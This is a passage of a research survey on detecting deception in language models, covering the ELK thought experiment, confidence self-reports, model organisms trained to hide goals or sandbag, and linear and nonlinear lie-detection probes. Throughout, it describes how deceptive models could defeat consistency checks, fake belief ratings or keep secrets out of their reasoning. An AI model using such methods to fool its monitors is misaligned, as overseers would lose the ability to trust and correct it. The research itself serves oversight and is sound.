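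In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether subtler checks could do better. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The AI may know that someone will tamper with the camera, even if the video looks normal. Another part of the system, the reporter, answers people's questions.

An honest reporter would translate what the AI knows into terms people understand. A bad reporter would instead answer with what a person would believe after watching the video. If the video doesn't show the tampering, the bad reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Its answers to related questions agree with each other because they all come from one model of what a person would believe.

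One way to expose the bad reporter is to look for strange patterns across many cases. Suppose some feature of the AI's plan helps it tamper with the camera, but people don't realise this. When the feature is present, the AI predicts a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. People who don't understand the feature would put the chance of each at 1%.

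The two reporters would give the following probabilities:

| | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Bad reporter | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The bad reporter predicts that the diamond will look safe half the time, but explains this as a person would, attributing half of those cases to tampering and half to real safety. Because either explanation is enough, the reporter almost never gives both together. An overseer who compared enough answers could notice that tampering and real safety coincide much less often than they would by chance.

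However, a bad reporter that anticipates this check can adjust its answers to hide the pattern without changing its predictions about the video. Christiano and colleagues note that it might look more consistent than the honest reporter, because it could shift the pattern in whichever direction scores better on the check.

They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. But they call their case "very far from watertight" and think there may be a check that makes cheating much harder than honesty. So a coherent falsehood certainly passes every purely logical check, but it is less certain that a model could find a falsehood that passes every practical check.

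### The cost of keeping up a premise

Some false premises are easy to maintain. To pretend that a company started in 1992, a model has to do little more than calculate its age from a different year, and language models routinely answer hypothetical questions of this kind.

A lie about a fact with many connections is harder to keep up. If the company won a well-known lawsuit in 1989, the model has to deny the lawsuit, change its date or say that a different company was involved. Each option conflicts with other facts, such as the judge's career or the history of the losing side. The model can't falsify everything, so the most useful questions are probably about where its false claims connect to facts it still reports truthfully. None of the studies above measured how long a model can keep up a false premise under this kind of questioning.

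Asking the questions in separate runs should also make lying harder, because within one conversation the model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit. Christiano and colleagues draw an analogy with a result in complexity theory about "provers" who try to convince a checker that a claim is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate have to tell a consistent story without either knowing what the checker asked the other. Working out such a story is generally infeasible even with exponential time.

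This result applies to the hardest problems, and keeping a lie consistent may not be one of them. A simple rule such as "treat 1992 as the founding year" would keep answers consistent across any number of runs, provided the model follows it every time. The analogy is more reassuring about elaborate deceptions, where no short rule determines all the answers.

For a very advanced system, lying could take less computation than honesty. An honest reporter has to translate the AI's knowledge into human terms, which may get harder as the AI's model of the world gets larger and stranger. A dishonest reporter mainly has to understand what people believe and which checks they can apply. In an illustration from Christiano and colleagues, the AI's model of the world is a trillion times the size of a person's, but a dishonest reporter can find the person's errors using a model only twice the size of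 the person's. Training that favoured less computation might then favour the dishonest reporter. This is a theoretical possibility, not an observation about existing models, but it is a reason to doubt that honesty will always be easier.

### Outside facts

Outside facts can make the check work again. A 1989 newspaper article about the company would refute the claim that it started in 1992, even if the model's answers were all consistent with each other.

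The overseer needs to know only some of the answers. Suppose they can independently check a random tenth of the implied answers, and that all of these answers are false. They would then catch the coherent liar 41% of the time by asking five questions, and 88% of the time by asking twenty.

These figures assume that the model can't tell which facts the overseer can verify. If it knew about the 1989 article, it could say that the company started in 1988. Evidence is therefore more useful if the model doesn't know that the overseer has it. For training, Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest using some data that the AI hasn't seen, so that it is less sure what its evaluators can detect.

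But they don't want to rely on outside evidence alone. Adding more cameras or sending someone to inspect the vault would help, but a capable enough system might interfere with these too. In the worst case, it could incapacitate the inspectors and write their report itself. This matters more for an agent that can edit the records an overseer would consult than for a model that only answers questions.

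Outside facts are also likely to be scarce where overseers most need them. Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for questions that people can't answer reliably themselves. Forecasts are a partial exception, because events eventually settle them. Other answers may be hard to verify but have consequences that are easy to check. For example, an overseer who can't check a model's estimate of a factory's output might still be able to check how much electricity the factory used.

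## What the model says about its own confidence

An overseer who can't check an answer against outside facts can still ask the model how likely the answer is to be true. This seems the easiest check to game, because the model can misstate its confidence. In experiments, models that mislead someone often admit it when the overseer asks, but it is much less clear that they would if they had a reason to hide it.

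### Asking a model to mark its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when shown its own answer. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.3 and "False" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words. Those other words are ignored, so P(True) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on tasks such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. The models tended to find their own answers too plausible. They judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their other answers to the same question. This would not help a model that gives the same false answer every time, because it would have no alternatives to compare.

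The same paper describes P(IK), short for "I know", which a model is trained to give before it answers, as a prediction of whether it will get the question right. This worked well on familiar kinds of question and partly carried over to new ones, where the predictions were poorly calibrated. P(True) is more relevant for catching lies. A lying model knows the right answer, so an honest P(IK) would be high and wouldn't reveal the lie, but an honest P(True) for the false answer would be low.

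Reading the probability a model gives to "True" avoids the randomness of sampling a single word, but it doesn't force the model to be honest. A model inclined to endorse its own false answer would give "True" a high probability, and training can alter these probabilities, as a later section describes. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to predict text, and left open how honest models trained for other objectives would be.

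### How grading discourages doubt

Later training can make a model's confidence less informative, even if nobody intends it to. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for preferred answers. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before this stage but matched it less closely afterward.

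They trace part of the wider problem to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains made-up facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

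p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure then expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

This would reward a model for acting on its real confidence, provided the grader knows the right answers. It helps less with questions nobody can grade, where a model with some other objective would lose nothing by overstating its confidence. As long as ordinary training produces overconfident models, a deliberate falsehood stated with 95% confidence won't stand out from honest mistakes.

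### Belief and commitment

The question "How confident are you?" can be about belief or commitment. A lawyer, for example, may be ready to defend a claim in court while privately doubting it. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks models two separate questions about each answer. The first is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and the second is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged, whether or not it is true. The model responds to each question by picking one of ten categories, which the researchers convert to scores from 0.05 to 0.95.

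The three main models were Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, all with openly available weights. The questions came from three benchmarks:

- ThoughtCrime, from which the researchers took 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each;
- DeceptionBench, with 300 scenarios that put the model under pressure or give it conflicting motives;
- MASK, from which they took 334 items about known facts and disinformation.

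Each model answered under five sets of instructions, followed by the same questions about belief and commitment.

| Condition | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Whatever its reasoning supports | None specified |
| Persuasive | The one it believes correct | Confident and authoritative |
| Plain Falsehood | Incorrect | Plain |
| Credible Falsehood | Incorrect | Apparently honest |
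| Inflated Falsehood | Incorrect | Apparently honest, with maximum certainty |

Asad and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-Nano, as a monitor to decide which answers were deceptive. It read the question, a reference answer, the model's written reasoning and its final answer, with the two ratings removed. It flagged an answer only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead someone, so ordinary mistakes didn't count.

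When told to give a false answer, the models lowered their belief ratings more than their commitment ratings. On ThoughtCrime, switching from Neutral to Plain Falsehood cut Qwen's average belief by 0.81 and its commitment by 0.54. The instruction to show maximum certainty made this gap much wider. Between Credible and Inflated Falsehood, commitment rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, while average belief never moved by more than 0.035. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while its belief fell from 0.073 to 0.054, almost the lowest score possible.

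This result shows that a single confidence score can mislead an overseer. If "confidence" means commitment, a prompt can double the score without making the model believe its answer any more. The result is weaker evidence that belief ratings resist pressure, because the prompt did not clearly ask the model to lie about its belief. It asked for "the highest confidence category you can justify", and the answer form labeled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence". The belief question also asked the model to use only its best estimate of the truth. A model could follow all these instructions by raising its commitment rating and leaving its belief rating unchanged.

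### Deception without an instruction to lie

Neither the Neutral nor the Persuasive prompt includes a request for a false answer, but the monitor still flagged about half of Qwen's and GLM's answers on DeceptionBench and about a quarter on MASK. Under the Neutral prompt on DeceptionBench, Qwen gave its flagged answers an average belief of 0.35 and its other answers 0.81. Its average commitment differed less, at 0.56 for flagged answers and 0.74 for the others.

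The next table shows how well each signal separated flagged answers from the rest under these two prompts, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |

Low belief was the best signal in all four cases. Subtracting belief from commitment did worse than belief alone. For GPT-OSS, belief scored only 0.60 and 0.68, but these figures are imprecise because the monitor had flagged few of its answers. Asad and colleagues also report scores of up to 0.99 when they pool all five conditions. Those scores are less informative because a signal can do well there just by reflecting which prompts asked for a falsehood.

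"Without an instruction to lie" also needs some qualification, because in one DeceptionBench scenario the request for a lie came from the scenario rather than the system prompt. The model plays a salesperson with counterfeit luxury goods and is asked how to make customers believe the goods are authentic. Qwen suggested describing their luxurious look without naming a brand, and rated this answer 0.75 for commitment and 0.05 for belief. It is also unclear what "factually correct" means for a sales tactic. The low belief rating might reflect a judgement that the customers would end up with a false belief, or that the tactic is wrong.

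A model told to write something false might report low belief in its answer only because it is repeating the instructions' description of it. To test this, the researchers showed each model its question and answer again in a fresh context, without the original instructions, reasoning or ratings. Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated their belief in the requested falsehoods on ThoughtCrime at about 0.05. For answers written under the Neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM gave average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56 to flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 to the others. So the original instructions don't explain most of the effect.

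The researchers also measured P(True), the probability the model gives to "True", in the fresh context, but it was less reliable. It broadly agreed with Qwen's ratings but not with GLM's, and for GLM it worked less well than asking for a rating in words. On DeceptionBench under the Neutral prompt, GLM's P(True) averaged 0.89 for flagged answers and 0.93 for the rest.

Commitment may matter more to the people who read the answers. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt and said which was more likely to influence their own thinking. In 78% of the comparisons that counted (37 of 47), they chose the answer for which the model had reported higher commitment. This doesn't show that commitment itself persuaded them, because one answer in each pair came from the ordinary Qwen model and the other from a version with extra training, and the two could have differed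 in many other ways.

The extra training used about 22,000 ethical dilemmas with the unethical option given as the answer, and no confidence ratings. It raised Qwen's commitment under the Neutral prompt by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, but barely changed its belief. Among DeceptionBench answers that the monitor flagged both before and after training, the share with high commitment rose from 5% to 40%. The retrained model was still good at recognising its deceptive answers when shown them. Training a model to choose bad answers therefore doesn't necessarily make it rate them as true.

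### False answers that a model rates as true

Training a model to give false answers can have a different effect. Asad and colleagues also tested published models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, and correctly otherwise. The cue was a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp.

In six of the twelve combinations of model and cue, the model behaved as intended and gave usable ratings. The prompts in these six contained no instruction to lie. The table shows the belief ratings for the false answers, and how well low ratings separated those answers from correct ones given without the cue.

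| Model | Cue | Average belief in false answers | AUROC of low belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Woman's name | 0.844 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Morning timestamp | 0.604 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Informal greeting | 0.548 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Morning timestamp | 0.575 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Woman's name | 0.866 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Informal greeting | 0.448 | 0.85 |

The check failed on the Qwen model trained on women's names. Its average belief was 0.889 for correct answers and 0.866 for false ones, so the ratings barely distinguished the two. Its commitment and token probabilities did no better than chance either. For the other five combinations, token probabilities often worked better than belief, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.98.

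It is hard to say whether that Qwen model is lying. It clearly has the right information, since it answered 97% of questions correctly when no woman's name appeared and only 6% when one did. But Asad and colleagues conclude that such models "behave as though they believe the false answer installed by training". The models' reasoning usually treats the false answer as correct, and the monitor flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers as deceptive. Nothing suggests that the models gain anything by misleading people, so this isn't strategic deception by Shi and colleagues' definition.

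However, a model that lies carefully could produce the same ratings and the same reasoning. A simpler possibility is that training taught the model to flip its answer on cue, and it then rates whatever it wrote as it would any other answer. In that case, the model may be neither lying nor reporting a settled belief.

Changing the incentives could tell us more. A strategic liar should stop lying when it no longer helps, for example when the overseer already has the right answer. A flipped answer or a sincere belief should depend less on what the overseer knows. Whichever explanation is right, the belief check has the same problem, because the same model can answer a question correctly in one prompt and falsely in another, and report high belief both times.

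### Would a deceptive model hide its belief?

In most of the experiments by Asad and colleagues, a model that misled someone admitted it afterwards. Before relying on this result, an overseer should consider how the researchers identified deception and whether the models had anything to gain by hiding it.

The monitor's labels depend heavily on the written reasoning, because its instructions are to treat an answer as non-deceptive if the reasoning shows no sign of an attempt to mislead. The monitor flagged 89% of the answers that human annotators called deceptive, but the annotators could read the reasoning too. The study therefore selects for deception that the model discusses openly, and a model that is open in its reasoning may well be open in its ratings.

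This can inflate the results. Suppose 60 of 200 answers are deceptive. In 50 of them, the reasoning reveals the deception and the model reports low belief. In the other 10, the reasoning shows no sign of it and the model reports the same high belief as for the 140 honest answers. The monitor flags only the 50, so if its flags are used as labels, low belief appears to detect deception with an AUROC of 1. Its real AUROC is (50 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 60, or about 0.92, and low belief misses all 10 concealed cases.

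In at least one case, the monitor could also see the belief rating, because the researchers had removed it from the final answer but not from the reasoning. GPT-OSS, told to give a false answer, wrote an article claiming that birds are surveillance drones, and noted in its reasoning that the right category was "Almost certainly incorrect". But the monitor was told that low belief alone wasn't evidence of deception, so this may not have affected many labels.

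A bigger problem is that the salesperson scenario gives the model a reason to mislead customers, but no reason to mislead whoever reads the ratings. A low belief rating wouldn't cause the overseer to block the answer, retrain the model or defeat its objective in any of the conditions. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test models trained to manipulate the ratings.

Faking a belief rating would take far less effort than keeping a story consistent across many related questions, since the model only has to choose a different category. If half of a model's deceptive answers came with the same ratings as its honest ones, an AUROC of 0.88 would fall to 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.69, and if all of them did, it would fall to 0.5.

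A fresh context removes the instructions that led to the lie, but it still contains the question. A model that answers a question falsely because of its subject could recognise the subject again and say it is confident in the false answer.

The belief question is still worth asking because it suits cases where a model misleads a customer or other third party under pressure but isn't trying to deceive its overseer. A low rating is a good reason to review an answer, but a high rating is much less informative because an honest model, a misinformed one and a determined liar could all give it.

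### Training a model to admit lying

If models don't always volunteer the truth about their answers, an overseer could try training them to. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, using 12 kinds of situation that tend to produce lies. In one, a chess-playing model learns that it will be shut down if it plays too well, and then picks a worse move than it otherwise would.

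Researchers first asked models with no special training whether they had lied. Qwen3 235B did very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. When asked within the original conversation, models sometimes repeated the lie.

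Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, using half of the lie types. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking an untrained model. More training didn't close the gap. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting sandbagging, although training on one kind of false denial of ability helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves.

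The detectors seem to have learned what particular lies look like, such as agreeing with a user or claiming to be unable to do something. This is a serious limitation because an overseer can train a detector only on lies that people have already thought of. An AUROC of 0.95 on those lies would overstate how well the detector handles new ones.

Some of the failures may instead occur because the model doesn't know why it gave an answer. In one set-up, the model learns from the prompt that a star marks the correct option. It then picks a wrong option because it is starred, but explains the choice in terms of the subject and doesn't mention the star. If the part of the process that writes the explanation has no access to the real cause, training won't get the model to report it.

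The labels are also uncertain. About a quarter of them changed when the researchers had GPT-5 review them. Some apparent lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model agrees with whatever the user suggests. Others may depend on a role, since a model playing a drug company's spokesperson might, in effect, hold different beliefs about a product recall. The models that answer falsely on cue pose a similar puzzle. Such cases make it hard to tell whether a detector has missed a lie or the researchers have labelled something else as one.

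The advantage of asking about "the AI in this conversation" suggests that models detect much of the lying by reading the transcript, not by using private knowledge of their own motives. For example, a model that knows the best chess move can recognise a bad one whoever played it. The overseer could therefore ask a different model, which would have less reason to protect the first model's lie but might not know the truth. Researchers have also trained probes on a model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" These probes don't depend on the answer being honest.

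## Probes that read confidence or honesty from inside the model

A model that denies lying might still have activations that resemble those of a lying model, which a probe could detect. But a probe learns to detect only the property that its training examples illustrate, so an uncertainty probe should miss a confident lie that a deception probe should, in principle, catch.

### How to build a linear probe

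Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token, usually thousands of numbers long. Most of the probes in this section are linear, which means that they take a weighted sum of these numbers. To build one, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect examples with labels, such as "honest" and "lie".
2. Run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer, for instance at the last token of the answer.
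3. Fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for lies and low for honest answers.
4. Choose a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of known honest answers exceed.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an answer's activations extend in that direction. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 1 and −1. An honest answer with activations (1, 2) would score −1, and a lie with activations (3, 1) would score 2. The usual formula for turning a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives a 27% chance of lying for the honest answer and 88% for the lie.

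The labels determine what the probe detects. The table shows how three perfect probes would respond. "High" means the probe flags the answer.

| What the model does | Uncertainty probe | Correctness probe | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a fact it knows | Low | Low | Low |
| Makes a wrong guess | High | High | Low |
| Repeats a misconception | Low | High | Low |
| Tells the same lie every time | Low | High | High |

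Real probes fall short of this. For example, a correctness probe trained only on ordinary errors might learn to detect unfamiliar subjects, and would then miss a lie about a familiar one.

### Uncertainty probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question once and recorded its activations. They then sampled ten answers to each question, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled it "high" or "low". They trained a probe to predict this label from the activations, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

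Across several models and question sets, the probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95. They did only slightly worse using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too.

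Kossen and colleagues also trained correctness probes on the same models. These were about as good as the semantic entropy probes at spotting wrong answers to familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 percentage points higher, although sampling ten answers still worked better. The semantic entropy probes may have done better than the correctness probes because correctness, unlike uncertainty, depends partly on facts outside the model. A correctness probe may therefore learn shortcuts, such as which subjects a particular test makes difficult.

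An accurate probe would give a low score to a lie that the model repeats every time, just as semantic entropy would. A probe that had instead learned to measure how well the model knows the subject would also give a low score, because a lying model knows the answer. Lying might produce activations that look like uncertainty, but Kossen and colleagues tested only ordinary questions, so their results don't show whether it does.

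### A deception probe and a corrected result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed a deception probe in 2025. They took true statements of fact and put each one after an instruction to be honest, then after an instruction to be dishonest. Because the statement stayed the same, the probe had to learn how the instruction changed the activations. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%.

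*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from AISI, repeated the work and found an error in how the published code set the threshold. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, the code should have averaged the token scores within each honest answer and set the threshold at the level that 1% of those averages exceeded. Instead, it pooled the tokens from all the answers and set the threshold at the level that 1% of token scores exceeded.

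An invented example shows how this could make a threshold too lenient. Suppose 97 of 100 honest answers have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other three have ten tokens each and high scores. The three short answers contain 0.15% of the tokens, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens. All three could exceed it, making the false-positive rate 3% instead of 1%.

Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The threshold error doesn't affect the probe's AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could shift the detection rate considerably.

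### Four detectors on prompted lies

Cooney and colleagues went on to compare four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model is lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- **Apollo probe:** this follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
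- **Did-You-Lie probe:** the overseer asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- **Unrelated-questions classifier:** the overseer asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie. A classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

To train the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in. They told the models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Models that were honest and models that denied lying both answered "no" when asked if they had lied, so the probe couldn't rely on that word alone.

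The first test used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers then used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and a general index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the Did-You-Lie probe scored only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set, compared with a median of 0.82.

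This is modest evidence that capable models represent their own dishonesty more clearly. It doesn't show that they would be easier to catch if they tried to avoid detection, because the researchers didn't ask the models to hide their lies from the probes or to keep the lies out of their reasoning.

### Finding a real lie to test

The lies that most concern overseers would come from a model's training rather than from a prompt. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behavior such as lying. But a false answer from one of these models isn't necessarily a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that the answer may be a reflex, part of a role, or something the model now believes.

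One of their examples is a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It might have planned to conceal its bias, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording. If it was a habit, a deception probe may be right to give it a low score.

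Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of published model organisms and found little in most of them. Some of these models appear in Liars' Bench, a 2025 test collection by Kretschmar and colleagues that covers both prompted and trained lies. Several detectors performed close to chance on many parts of the collection. That may be partly because the detectors are weak and partly because some of the statements labeled as lies don't contradict what the model believes.

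One part of Liars' Bench counts a model's wrong answer to a harmful-sounding question as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless wordings. When Cooney and colleagues had another model review these examples, it disagreed with 34% of the answer labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The researchers weren't sure how much this affected the published results.

They built 13 model organisms of their own by pairing seven hidden behaviours with two closely related 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and dropping one of the 14 combinations because the model didn't lie consistently enough. They described each behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly, and trained the model on the edited responses without the prompt.

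One of these models assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it notes in its reasoning that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing it, then says it has no information.

The researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether some of the beliefs carried over to new situations. On questions where gender mattered indirectly, their two versions showed the intended assumption in 60% and 78% of cases on average, compared with 49% for the male version from Liars' Bench. These results make it more plausible that the models hold the beliefs they deny, but the reasoning might not reflect what drives their answers.

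### From prompted lies to trained ones

Three of the detectors did much worse when the lies came from training rather than prompting. The table shows their median scores on prompted lies by the original Qwen models and on lies by the model organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
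| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. But the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary instructions and responses, and few of the lies the model was trained to tell can have scored above it. A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. An overseer could try resetting the threshold using known honest answers to similar questions, but with an AUROC of 0.75 the probe would still make many errors.

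The detectors seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender secret in the original model's prompt instead of training it in, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed at about chance, so they apparently don't work on this kind of lie, whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained version probably came from the fine-tuning.

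The reasoning judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had discarded any supposed lie for which the model's reasoning didn't reveal its belief, so the judge was reading the same evidence they had used to select the test cases. Asad and colleagues' monitor had the same problem. The test therefore excluded any model that kept its secret out of its reasoning.

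On prompted lies, the judge scored 0.95 or more on many models that write out their reasoning, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't. This suggests that the 0.82 is weak evidence of how the judge would do on a model that conceals its reasons or doesn't write them down.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is hard to avoid. To test a lie detector, researchers must know that a model believes the opposite of what it says, and establishing that is a form of lie detection. So the test can include only lies that some method has already exposed. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

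### Larger probes and more varied training

Newer results are more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a larger probe on seven of the AISI organisms. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

The probe's training data consisted of about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a lie. In many of the conversations, the assistant first answers a question either truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. The assistant says "yes" or "no", giving four combinations. A false first answer followed by an honest admission counts as honest, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising false answers or the word "yes".

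The probe is also nonlinear, a small neural network that reads six layers and every token in the final exchange. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same data had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86 at the deeper layers. The more complex design therefore accounts for at least 0.09 of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the other differences, which include the training data and the honest answers used for comparison.

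In that comparison, the conversation still included the model's reasoning, which mentioned the secret. In a harder test, the researchers removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They filled in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", so the model could not choose its answer, and compared the probe's scores.

The harder test also included an eighth organism, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud company. The table shows the share of lies the probe caught at a false-positive rate of at most 2%. It also shows a simpler check, self-report, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" in reply to the same question.

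| Behaviour that the model denies | Probe AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
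| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median detection rate was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report, so the probe had no clear advantage overall. The two methods did well on different models. An overseer who used both might catch more but also raise more false alarms.

A detection rate of 40% is low for checking individual answers. If one denial in a hundred were a lie, 10,000 denials would include 100 lies. The probe would catch 40 of them and raise about 198 false alarms, so only 17% of its flags would be correct.

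It could be more useful for auditing a single model. An auditor who asked 50 questions about one suspected goal would expect about 20 flags if the model were lying and one if it were honest, provided these rates held for that model. For the maths organism, the auditor would expect only two or three flags if it were lying and one if it were honest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when the subject hasn't come up. When they added an earlier exchange in which the model answered a maths question badly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the exchange also put evidence of the lie into the conversation, which may have made the lie easier to detect.

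The organism that promotes a cloud company raises a similar issue, because it pursues its goal only if the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe flagged 2% of the model's denials. Those denials may have been sincere, since the model behaves normally with free users. Either way, an auditor who tests a model while its goal is inactive might not detect the goal.

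The probes did better on falsehoods that nobody had planted for an experiment. The researchers put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, and another model judged whether the answers were deceptive. On models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probes had AUROCs of 0.98 or more. Self-report did less well on the Qwen models, at 0.70 to 0.96. But the test excluded more than 80% of the answers because the judge didn't consider them clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. Less blatant falsehoods might be harder to detect.

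### What else a probe might be reading

A probe can learn any difference between its honest and deceptive examples. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe might learn to detect the instruction.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this kind of mistake. Models answered factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, six of the eight probes separated the two sets of answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94.

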